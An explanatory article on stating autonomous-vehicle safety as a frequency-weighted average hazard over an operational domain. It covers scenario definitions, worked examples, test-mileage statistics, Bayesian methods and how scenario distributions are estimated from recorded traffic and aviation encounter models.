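# Measuring the safety of autonomous systems as average hazard over likely scenarios

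## What does it mean to average hazard over an operational domain?

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car or delivery drone, that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. Such a system may meet far too many situations for anyone to show it is safe by testing it in all of them, so engineers and regulators often state its safety as an average. They describe the situations in which the system will work, estimate how often each one arises, measure how badly the system does in each, and average the results, giving more weight to common situations. The result is a single figure, such as the probability of a crash in a randomly chosen situation or the expected number of deaths per hour of driving.

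EU regulation already uses such figures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the terms on which the EU approves the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an indicative criterion for market entry, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Under guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the manufacturer quantifies the risk that remains in scenarios where a collision may be unavoidable, combines these risks into a "global residual risk" for the vehicle in its intended conditions of use, and compares the total with a threshold.

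### Domain, scene and scenario

The *operational domain* of a system is the conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as the roads, weather, speeds and traffic. Driving standards call this the operational design domain, or ODD, and the European Commission's definition also includes geographic and time-of-day restrictions. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, at up to 60 km/h, in any weather except snow. The average would then exclude whatever the car would do in snow, so an average hazard means little unless the domain is stated with it.

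A *scene* is a snapshot of the road, everything on it, the condition of each participant and the relations among them. A *scenario* is a sequence of scenes over a limited time, such as a van pulling into the lane ahead, braking, and moving off again. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) credits both definitions to Ulbrich and colleagues and notes that the safety standard ISO 21448 has since adopted them in slightly different words.

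Experts discussing what might go wrong want scenarios described in plain language, while a simulator needs numbers. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of detail to serve both. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a car following a truck round a motorway curve. A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges of measurable quantities, sometimes with a probability distribution over each range. A concrete scenario gives every quantity one value. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) gives an example in which "high speed" on a straight road becomes a range of 10 to 20 metres per second in the logical scenario and exactly 15 in the concrete one. Later authors have added an abstract level, which puts the verbal description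 into a formal language. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) still builds on this scheme.

Averaging requires only two of these levels. A *scenario type* is a logical scenario, which leaves parameters such as gap and speed unspecified, and a *concrete scenario* gives every parameter a value.

Neurohr and colleagues point out that the word "concrete" is ambiguous. It could refer to the conditions that a tester sets before a run, or to the full course of events that the run produces. The two differ as soon as the system under test takes part. The tester can decide where the van starts and when it swerves, but can only find out how the car reacts after the run, from a complete record of everyone's positions and speeds. Here a concrete scenario consists of the starting state, the surroundings and what the other actors do, all of which are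 settled before the run. The *state sequence* is the record that the run produces.

### Hazard as a number

In safety standards a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that brakes hard for no reason on a motorway. Engineers list the hazards and then rate them. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing errors in AI-based driving, follows the car industry's standard ISO 26262 and grades severity from S0 to S3, exposure from E0 to E4 and controllability from C0 to C3. Exposure is how likely the relevant conditions are to arise, and controllability is how far the people involved can still avert the harm. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the standard for scenario-based evaluation of automated driving, uses a related yes-or-no category, the "hazardous scenario", in which harm occurs unless something other than the driving system prevents it.

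The quantity being averaged is the *hazard score*, h(x), a number that measures how badly the system does in a concrete scenario x. The simplest score is 1 for a crash and 0 for no crash. A score can also be an expected severity, so that a fatal collision counts for more than a scraped bumper. If the same scenario can end in different ways, the score can be a crash probability. A safety engineer would probably call this risk rather than hazard. The nearest thing to a hazard in the engineer's sense is a whole class of scenarios. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) treats a functional scenario, which is such a class, as the analogue of a hazard in traditional risk assessment.

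### The formula

The last ingredient is the *operational distribution*, p(x), the probability with which each concrete scenario occurs in real use. Developers usually estimate it from recorded traffic. With it, the average hazard is

θ = ∫ h(x) p(x) dx

x is the list of values that define a concrete scenario, such as speeds, gaps and road friction. Most of these values vary continuously, so p(x) is a probability density, and p(x) dx is the probability of meeting a scenario in a small neighbourhood of x. The integral multiplies each scenario's score by this probability and adds up the products over the whole operational domain. Because the probabilities add up to one, θ is an average of the scores.

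For example, suppose that cut-ins, in which another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead, differ only in the gap they leave. Suppose also that the car crashes whenever the gap is under two metres and never otherwise, and that one cut-in in 100,000 leaves a gap that small. Then h(x) is 1 for gaps under two metres and 0 for all others, so the integral equals the probability of a gap under two metres, and the average hazard of a cut-in is 10⁻⁵.

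*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the crash/no-crash case this way and calls the result, θ, the *probability of failure per scenario*. The score is an indicator function, equal to 1 if the scenario causes a failure and 0 if it does not. θ is then the long-run fraction of scenarios in which the vehicle fails, when concrete scenarios are drawn independently from the operational distribution. "Failure" can be any event the assessor cares about, including a near miss, so two published values of θ may differ simply because one counts near misses and the other does not.

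Other papers compute the same kind of average but define its terms differently. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) multiplies the crash probability by the consequences of the crash and by the exposure, then integrates over all scenarios in the domain, so its score is an expected severity. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) calls the average "residual risk". Its x is an entire sequence of events, including the system's own actions, so the car's skill affects the distribution of x, because a good driver makes bad sequences rare. If x is instead fixed before the run, the car's skill affects h(x). Both definitions of x give the same average for the same car in the same traffic.

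Zhao and colleagues also point out that an operational domain is a set, which determines which scenarios count but not how often they happen. Averaging over the domain requires a distribution on it, and the domain with its distribution corresponds to what software engineers call an operational profile. Two companies may run the same car in the same city at the same permitted speeds, one mostly at rush hour and the other mostly at night. Their average hazards can differ even though their domains are identical. The driving system can also shift the distribution. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) observes that exposure to a class of scenarios cannot be independent of the driving system. For example, if a car leaves long gaps, other drivers are more likely to move into them.

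In practice assessors rarely handle the whole integral at once. They divide the domain into scenario types and work out

θ = Σ θᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of all scenarios that belong to type i, and θᵢ is the average hazard within that type. Zhao and colleagues obtain this from the law of total probability. It holds exactly on two conditions. Within each type, the average θᵢ must still weight the concrete scenarios by how often they occur. And the types must not overlap. The second condition takes some care, because *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) allows a single concrete scenario from a test drive to belong to several logical scenarios. If a van cuts in while a pedestrian is on the road, the assessor has to assign the event to one type or create a new type for the combination. Counting it under both would make the shares add up to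 more than one.

### A worked example

For example, a car's domain might contain only three types of scenario: *ordinary following*, where it drives behind another vehicle and nothing unusual happens; a *cut-in*, where a vehicle moves into its lane ahead of it; and a *pedestrian on the road*. The numbers are invented, but in real driving the dangerous type is typically also the rare one.

| Scenario type | Share of scenarios, pᵢ | Crash probability, θᵢ | Contribution, θᵢpᵢ | Part of the average |
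|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary following | 0.9 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 4% |
| Cut-in | 0.0999 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 48% |
| Pedestrian on the road | 0.0001 | 10⁻² | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 48% |
| All scenarios | 1 | | 2.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% |

The average hazard, θ, is about 2.09 × 10⁻⁶, or one crash in about 479,000 scenarios. Pedestrians appear in only one scenario in 10,000 but account for almost half of θ, while following makes up 90% of the driving and accounts for 4%. Halving the crash probability in pedestrian scenarios would therefore reduce θ by about 24%, compared with about 2% for following.

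Without the weights, the mean of the three crash probabilities is about 3.3 × 10⁻³, or one crash in 300 scenarios, which is roughly 1,600 times the weighted figure. Using this plain mean amounts to assuming that a third of all scenarios have a pedestrian on the road. A pass rate over a catalogue of test scenarios, however large, therefore estimates average hazard only if the catalogue mirrors real use or the assessor corrects for the difference. JRC also requires manufacturers who rely on simulated scenarios to weight each one by how often it occurs, and warns that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions.

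The weights of rare scenarios matter too. If pedestrians appear in two scenarios out of ten thousand instead of one, and the share of following scenarios falls to match, θ rises from 2.09 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.09 × 10⁻⁶, even though the car has not changed.

### Per scenario, trip, mile or hour

So far θ has been a probability per scenario, but safety targets come in many other units. He and colleagues give the examples of a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. ISO allows a test objective to be a rate per hour of operation or a relative frequency within a given scenario. *STEAM & MoSAFE* mentions the mean distance between crashes.

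Zhao and colleagues sort the options into two groups. Scenarios and trips are separate trials that each either end in failure or don't, while miles and hours accumulate continuously. The natural measure is a probability for the first group and a rate of occurrence for the second. To convert between the two, an assessor needs to know how many scenarios the vehicle meets per hour or mile. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines exposure as the expected number of encounters with a scenario category per hour of driving. If eᵢ is the exposure to type i and N is the sum of all the exposures, then the share pᵢ is eᵢ/N, and the expected number of crashes per hour is Σ θᵢeᵢ, which equals Nθ.

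Suppose the car in the example meets 60 scenarios an hour, averages 30 miles an hour and makes trips of 20 minutes.

| Unit | Scenarios per unit | Expected crashes per unit | One crash in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1 | 2.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 479,000 scenarios |
| Mile | 2 | 4.18 × 10⁻⁶ | 239,000 miles |
| Trip | 20 | 4.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 24,000 trips |
| Hour | 60 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 8,000 hours |

The probability of at least one crash on a trip of n scenarios is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ if the scenarios are independent. For values this small, it is approximately nθ. Independence may not hold, since a car whose perception fails once in heavy rain may well fail again a minute later. The expected number of crashes is the same whether or not the scenarios are independent.

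The conversion also works backwards, from a target to the performance it requires. Myers and Saigol divide a tolerable rate λ of severe outcomes per hour by the exposure e to a functional scenario, which gives the largest acceptable proportion of encounters that end severely. If λ is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the example car meets a pedestrian on the road 0.006 times an hour, or about once every 167 hours, up to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ of those encounters may end severely. The car encounters ordinary following 54 times an hour, so the limit there is 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, about 9,000 times lower. Myers and Saigol apply λ to each functional scenario separately. A system with a hundred functional scenarios, each just inside its limit, could therefore produce severe outcomes at almost a hundred times λ, so whoever sets λ has to allow for the number of scenarios.

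Targets also differ in what they count. The European figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour is a rate of deaths, while the example gives a rate of crashes. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) connects such measures by multiplying the rate at which a scenario occurs by three conditional probabilities: that the system behaves hazardously in the scenario, that this behaviour leads to a collision, and that the collision injures someone. The product is a rate of injury. At 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes an hour, the example car would stay within the European figure only if it caused fewer than one death per 1,250 crashes.

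The framework has a second version of the chain, for exposure expressed as a proportion of driving time. In this version, the hazardous behaviour occurs at its own rate while the scenario lasts. This suits ordinary following, which is a continuing condition rather than an event. Counting per scenario works less well for following, because a stretch of it can be cut into pieces of any length, whereas a cut-in has a fairly natural beginning and end. If an analyst splits each stretch in the example into two halves, each with half the crash probability, the car meets 114 scenarios an hour instead of 60. Its average hazard per scenario drops from 2.09 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.10 × 10⁻⁶, although the car is no safer and still has 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes an hour.

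A figure per scenario is comparable between two systems only if the analysts divided the driving into scenarios in the same way. Rates per hour or per mile don't depend on that division. But an hourly rate doesn't show which scenarios the hours contained, and it changes when the mix of driving changes, even if the car performs as well as before in each type of scenario. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the best unit is a scenario, a trip or a mission. They think the answer depends on how data on the particular vehicle come in, and on whether the units are independent and similar enough for the statistics to be valid.

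## Why are safety claims stated as averages over sampled scenarios?

Safety claims are stated as averages because testers cannot run every scenario in the operational domain, and nobody can yet prove that a system which learned its behaviour from data and works in open surroundings will never fail. The people who decide whether to allow the system on the road still need a number to compare with human drivers, or with a risk that society already accepts. Average hazard is such a number, and testers can estimate it from a random sample of scenarios with a stated margin of error. Engineers debated most of these points long before self-driving cars, in work on nuclear reactors, telephone systems and airliners.

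### Why not test every scenario?

Suppose ten quantities describe a cut-in, and a tester wants to try ten values of each. There are then 10¹⁰ concrete scenarios, and a simulator running one per second would take about 317 years to run them all. Each additional quantity multiplies the total by ten. He et al. call this growth the curse of dimensionality.

In some branches of engineering, a few widely spaced tests are enough. A beam that holds ten tonnes, for example, will also hold five. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why software testers cannot reason this way. A small change in the input to a digital system can produce a completely different output, and failures come more from particular, non-obvious combinations of events than from too much of one identifiable stress. A car that brakes in time when the gap is 10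 metres and when it is 12 may still brake too late at 11.

Some testers reply that they can divide the domain into classes and test each class at least once, which they call coverage. Zhao and colleagues object that the choice of where to divide a continuous quantity such as speed is arbitrary. They add that even after a car has passed tests in every class, its probability of crashing remains unknown, because coverage measures which parts of the domain were tested, not how often the car will fail there. Coverage is still useful for finding gaps in a test programme.

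### Why not prove that the system cannot fail?

The size of the domain would not matter if an analyst could prove the system safe. In formal verification, the analyst builds a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings and proves that no scenario the model permits ends in failure. He and colleagues accept that this has worked for systems in simple environments. With large learned models in open traffic, they argue, either the computation becomes too large or the analyst must allow for so much uncertainty that the method rejects safe behaviour. They know of no autonomous vehicle that anyone has shown to be crash-free in real traffic.

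Littlewood and Strigini raised a different difficulty, which more computing power does not remove. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, but the product has to work in the real world. If the description omits black ice, the proof does not cover it. Proofs can also contain mistakes, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce these greatly. They thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of none that qualified.

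### Why a single number?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the US rates for human drivers as 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To say whether an autonomous car is better or worse, a regulator needs the same kind of rate for the car. A regulator could also compare the car's rate with what the public will accept. He et al. cite a survey in which half the respondents would accept a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population".

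Even targets this strict can leave a substantial chance of failure when a system is used heavily. Littlewood and Strigini point out that under the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure. That estimate covers only one of the many systems on each aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini considered it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers treat every other risk numerically. The guidelines for certifying airliner software did exempt it. Their drafters had looked for a way to estimate the probability of remaining software errors, concluded that no available method gave results they could trust, and prescribed good practice and documentation instead of a numerical target. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the real requirement was still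 a very low failure probability, and that the certification method could not show the software had met it. Someone who rejects numerical targets for autonomous cars can cite the aviation precedent, but has to answer the same objection.

There is a separate dispute about whether one number can express a risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) wrote *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* while critics were attacking a large US study of reactor accidents. They proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a list of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of a scenario, its probability and its damage. When each scenario's score is its expected severity, the average hazard combines these probabilities and damages into one number, θ = Σ pᵢxᵢ.

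Kaplan and Garrick themselves found it misleading to define risk as "probability times consequence", which reduces it to an average, and preferred "probability and consequence". A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills one person and a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that kills a thousand both average 0.001 deaths, but few people would call them the same risk. They therefore defined risk as a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Because analysts are also unsure of the probabilities, Kaplan and Garrick then replaced the curve with a family of curves, each marked with a degree of confidence.

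Kaplan and Garrick's objection is strongest when the hazard score adds scraped bumpers to deaths. When the score is 1 for a fatal crash and 0 for anything else, the curve has a single step whose height is θ, so averaging removes no information about severity that was in the score. It still hides which scenarios the deaths come from. Kaplan and Garrick also denied that any risk is acceptable in isolation, because whether to accept it depends on the benefits and on what the alternatives would cost. On that view, a threshold for θ can inform a decision but can't settle it.

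### How a sample can stand for the whole domain

Kaplan and Garrick's analysts had to estimate the likelihood of each scenario, but software engineers could get it more easily by finding out how customers used a program. An operational profile lists everything a system does, with the probability of each operation. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the idea to a 1987 book that he wrote with two colleagues. They wanted tests to resemble real use, so that the reliability they measured would match what customers experienced. In a telephone example from Musa (1999), fax calls have a probability of 0.15, so a tester who followed the profile would devote 15 of every 100 test cases to faxes.

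Musa's reasons were partly commercial. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993), he points out that if a deadline cuts testing short, the operations people use most will have been tested most. Others extended the operational profile from single operations to whole sessions of use. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes modeling usage as a Markov chain, which gives each move from one step to the next a fixed probability, so that testers can generate realistic sequences at random. It adds that such statistical methods were not widely used at the time.

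Random sampling gets round the impossible number of scenarios. If a tester draws n scenarios independently from the operational distribution and sees k failures, the estimate of θ is k/n, and its standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(θ(1 − θ)/n)

This expression depends on how rare failure is, but not on the number of possible scenarios. A domain with 10¹⁰ concrete scenarios needs no more tests than one with a thousand, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

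The formula assumes that tests are independent and that the probability of failure stays constant. Zhao and colleagues warn that this probability may not stay constant, because developers keep updating the software and the roads keep changing. A bad update can do unlimited harm. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an assessor can trust a repaired program as much as the old one only after the repaired program has also run for a long time without failing.

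### How many trials without a failure?

Developers of a very safe system hope to see no failures at all during testing, and then k/n is zero, which is plainly too optimistic. They can still calculate an upper bound. If the true probability of failure per trial is θ, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − θ)ⁿ. To rule out a given θ at 95% confidence, the tester chooses n large enough to make such a run of luck no more than 5% likely:

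(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − θ) ≈ 3/θ

The last step uses the approximations ln(1 − θ) ≈ −θ for small θ and ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. Showing that a car fails in fewer than one scenario in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 scenarios without a failure. The 95% means that a car exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular car is within the limit.

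Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to driving, treating each mile as a trial. If θ is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, n is about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet of 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

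The figure of 275 million miles is a best case, because it assumes no deaths. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. One twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe 74%. After a single death, the distance needed for the same bound rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would require observing 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

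The required distance depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The 3/θ rule gives about 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and about 1.6 million for reported crashes, so Kalra and Paddock consider these distances achievable by test-driving. The distance also depends on the confidence level. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, and at that level the distance for deaths drops to 64 million miles.

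A larger fleet of ten thousand cars, driven at the same pace, would cover 275 million miles in only about 46 days. But a developer with that many cars on the road has in effect already launched the product. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) emphasises that it may be impossible to measure the safety of these vehicles accurately until a great many are in use.

Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar result for software in 1993 using a different method, Bayesian statistics. In this method, an observer starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate, called the prior, and revises it as evidence comes in. If the observer starts with no opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000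 and a one-in-ten chance of running another 9,000. To have an even chance of running another billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first and later repairs improve reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control system whose total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures it had reached by the fortieth failure, and 70 times the average it had reached by the 130th. They concluded that no statistical technique would solve the problem, because there wasn't enough evidence.

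### From counting miles to testing scenarios

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods. According to Zhao and colleagues, the industry has largely resisted mile-counting because of its cost and risk, and prefers to test cars in scenarios chosen for their difficulty.

Zhao and colleagues describe a test drive as a random sequence of concrete scenarios drawn from the operational distribution, if one ignores how scenarios overlap on the road. Driving miles is therefore already a way of sampling scenarios, so the two approaches have more in common than the debate suggests. Driving is a slow way to sample because most scenarios that arise in traffic are uneventful.

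The car in the previous section's example meets two scenarios per mile, and one scenario in 10,000 has a pedestrian on the road. Showing that the car crashes in fewer than one in 100 pedestrian scenarios takes about 300 of them without a crash. The car would have to drive about 1.5 million miles in ordinary traffic to meet that many, but a team with a test track and a dummy could stage them in a few weeks. Multiplying the bound of 1 in 100 by the share of 1 in 10,000 then shows that pedestrian scenarios contribute at most 10⁻⁶ to θ.

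The number of test scenarios needed falls most for rare and dangerous types. Ordinary following makes up nine tenths of the car's scenarios, and bounding its contribution at the same 10⁻⁶ still takes about 2.7 million of them without a crash. Only a simulator can run that many cheaply.

Staged tests also require the team to know how often each type of scenario occurs, which road testing does not, because on the road each type turns up in its natural proportion. A team that stages the pedestrian scenario has to get the figure of one in 10,000 from another source, along with the frequencies of different gaps and speeds within each type.

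Road driving can also produce scenarios that nobody thought to include in a catalogue of staged tests. Kaplan and Garrick faced a similar complaint about reactors, that the list of scenarios was incomplete, and suggested adding a category called "other". An analyst can treat the fact that nothing in this category has happened yet as evidence of how rare it is. By the 3/θ rule, if a million independently recorded scenarios have all fitted the catalogue, then at 95% confidence no more than about three in a million fall outside it. This limits how often unknown scenarios arise but doesn't show how the car would behave in them, so a cautious assessor would assume that it crashes in all of them.

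### Provable probabilistic safety

He and colleagues propose "provable probabilistic safety", in which a developer proves that a system's average hazard is below a stated threshold τ, without claiming that nothing can go wrong. The developer then improves the system and lowers the threshold in stages. Individual failures are allowed as long as the average stays below the threshold.

They choose averages by rejecting the alternatives. Proving that a complex system will never fail is infeasible, for the reasons given above. Testing in simulation is feasible, but simulated cars and traffic differ from real ones, so the result may understate the danger. Testing in the real world avoids that error but is expensive and puts people at risk.

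Their scheme has two parts. Formal verification covers whatever region of the domain it can manage, and within that region the developer proves that no failure occurs. Statistics cover the rest. There, it is sufficient to show that

θ̂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₃ < τ

where θ̂ is the failure rate in the sampled simulations. The term e₁ is the sampling error, e₂ is the error from differences between the simulated system and the real one, and e₃ is the error from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. The inequality itself is straightforward, since it adds every possible error to the estimate and checks that the total is still below the limit. Its value is that it obliges a developer to put a figure on the simulator's faults as well as on the luck of the draw.

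Those figures are hard to get. He and colleagues call e₂ challenging to calculate, say that e₃ is hard to quantify because the distributions are irregular and high-dimensional, and suggest research directions for both. The sampling error is no easier to reduce. One statistical method they list bounds the failure rate at ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ after N independent tests without a failure. The 3/θ rule comes from this formula. They acknowledge that N becomes impractically large for aircraft and cars, and look to methods such as importance sampling, in which testers draw dangerous scenarios more often and then correct for the oversampling.

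They average over the weather because it does not depend on what the car does. Where people react to the car, they suggest instead assuming the worst behaviour that is reasonable to expect given law and experience, which gives a higher and more cautious estimate of hazard than averaging over real traffic.

He and his colleagues rate their approach as reliable as a proof of no failure and almost as feasible as simulation. The reliability claim seems too strong, because the bound depends on estimates of how far the model differs from the world, and Littlewood and Strigini had already identified that gap as the weakness of proofs in general. The proposal is better understood as a precise statement of what a developer would have to show, which nobody has yet done for a car in open traffic.

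### Using what is already known

A car's developers have evidence about its safety before the tests, from design reviews, simulations and the record of earlier versions, but all the mileage figures above ignore it. A Bayesian analysis can include this evidence, but the assessor must normally specify a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could defend one in detail. An optimistic prior could make a dangerous car look safe.

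Conservative Bayesian inference, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, requires assessors to specify their prior beliefs only partially. They state what the evidence supports, update every prior consistent with it using the test results, and report the least favourable answer.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and assumes nothing else about it. The least favourable prior consistent with this puts 90% of the probability at exactly a tenth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate, where an unacceptable car is hardest to detect. The table shows how many miles without a death would then make the assessor 95% sure that the car is no worse than a human driver.

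| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

At 90%, prior evidence cuts the requirement from 275 million miles to 76 million. At 50%, the requirement is slightly longer than the standard one, because the method makes cautious assumptions about whatever the prior evidence doesn't specify. At 95%, the assessor was already convinced before the road test, so the decision doesn't require it.

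With this method, much of the case for safety therefore rests on the prior rather than on road testing. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much confidence a good track record can justify. If a development method has produced n products and all n met their target, an observer who began with no opinion should put the probability that the next will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes in a row. For the assessor in the example, that would mean eight earlier and comparable cars, each already known to cause deaths at no more than a tenth of the human rate. Littlewood and Strigini expected that combining such evidence with test results would only slightly raise the level of safety that engineers could demonstrate. Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about the method, though they too regard finding suitable priors for autonomous vehicles as an open problem.

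## Where does the distribution of scenarios come from?

To calculate average hazard, an assessor needs the operational distribution, p(x). The four main options are to measure it in recorded driving, generate it with a traffic simulation, ask experts for frequencies, or do without frequencies and treat all scenarios alike. Recordings are the most direct source, but they contain very few of the dangerous scenarios that contribute most to the average, and much of the effort goes into making up for that shortage.

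### Counting and measuring recorded scenarios

An analyst who works from recordings begins with one scenario type and a rule for recognising it. For a cut-in, the rule might be that a vehicle crosses the lane marking and becomes the nearest one ahead. A program searches the recordings for every stretch of driving that fits the rule and extracts its parameters, such as gap and speed. The analyst divides the number of matching stretches by the hours of driving to get the exposure to the type, and fits a probability density to the parameters to get the distribution within the type.

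In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2026) extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic. They fitted a distribution to the difference in speed between the vehicles and the distance between them when the cut-in begins. These two numbers are enough because their test assumes that the other vehicle keeps a constant speed, moves sideways along a fixed curve and does not react to the car behind it. They used the distribution to set up a pass/fail test, but calculating an average would require the same kind of fit. It would also require the exposure, which an analyst can only get from recordings that cover a known number of hours and are a fair sample of driving.

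Estimating how often rare scenario types occur takes many hours of driving. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a review led by the Dutch research organisation TNO, mentions exposure estimates based on 6,000 km of driving on public roads. At 30 miles an hour, the example car would cover that distance in about 124 hours and meet about 745 cut-ins, enough to estimate their rate with a standard error of roughly 4%. But on average it would meet only 0.75 pedestrians on the road, and it would have a 47% chance of meeting none. Pedestrians account for almost half of the car's average hazard, yet estimating their rate with a standard error of 10% would take about 100 encounters, or half a million miles.

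An analyst can fit the density in two ways. A parametric fit assumes a family of curves, such as the normal distribution, and uses the data only to find the mean and spread. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every recorded value and adds the bumps up, so the curve follows the shape of the data. De Gelder and colleagues note that the kernel method needs more data and works poorly with many parameters. For example, if each parameter is divided into ten intervals, two parameters make 100 cells, and 11,701 cut-ins average 117 per cell. Five parameters make 100,000 cells, so most are empty.

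A common workaround is to assume that the parameters are independent, fit a distribution to each one separately and multiply the results. This can badly misestimate the probability of dangerous combinations. Suppose that one cut-in in 100 leaves a short gap, and that in one in 100 the other vehicle is much slower than the car. Under independence, both happen together in one cut-in in 10,000. If half of the short gaps involve a much slower vehicle, the combination occurs in one cut-in in 200, or 50 times as often. Assuming independence could also overestimate how often the combination occurs, if drivers avoid pulling in closely ahead of faster traffic.

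### Why the tail is hardest to fit

The tail of a distribution consists of extreme values that rarely occur, such as very short gaps. In the earlier example, the car crashes only when a cut-in leaves less than two metres, which happens once in 100,000 cut-ins. A record of 11,701 cut-ins would contain 0.12 such gaps on average and would have an 89% chance of containing none. By the 3/θ rule, a record with none only rules out probabilities above about 1 in 3,900. An analyst who reports a lower figure is relying on the shape of the fitted curve.

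The choice of curve can greatly change the estimated share of very short gaps. Suppose the recorded gaps have a mean of 30 metres and a standard deviation of 10. A normal curve puts 0.26% of gaps under two metres, and about half of those are below zero, which is impossible. A gamma curve with the same mean and standard deviation allows only positive values and puts fewer than two gaps in 100 million under two metres. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 160,000. A sample of 11,701 cut-ins could show which of these two curves fits the bulk of the data better, but it could not distinguish between curves that differ only below two metres.

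Kernel estimates have a similar weakness, because below the shortest recorded gap the curve depends only on how wide the analyst made the bumps. De Gelder and colleagues find that work on scenario exposure has rarely discussed the uncertainty of these probabilities. Researchers who have estimated it have used bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the recorded values, refitting the curve each time and checking how much it varies. But none of these samples can contain a gap shorter than the shortest one recorded, so bootstrapping may make the tail look better known than it is. The example car would need about ten million cut-ins, or 50 million miles, to record 100 gaps of under two metres.

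### Encounter models in aviation

Aviation engineers have worked with the same shortage of data since the 1980s, when they needed to evaluate TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. They built *encounter models*, which are probability distributions over how two aircraft move in about the last minute before they pass each other. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) explains that near collisions are too rare for analysts to test a system on observed encounters alone, so they have to generalise from the radar data they have and generate millions more encounters.

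The US research organisation MITRE completed the first such model in 1984, using data from 12 radar sites and representing only vertical motion. Kochenderfer and colleagues, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, used 130 radars. Their model of traffic under air traffic control drew on nine months of data, which contained more than 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009, *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*).

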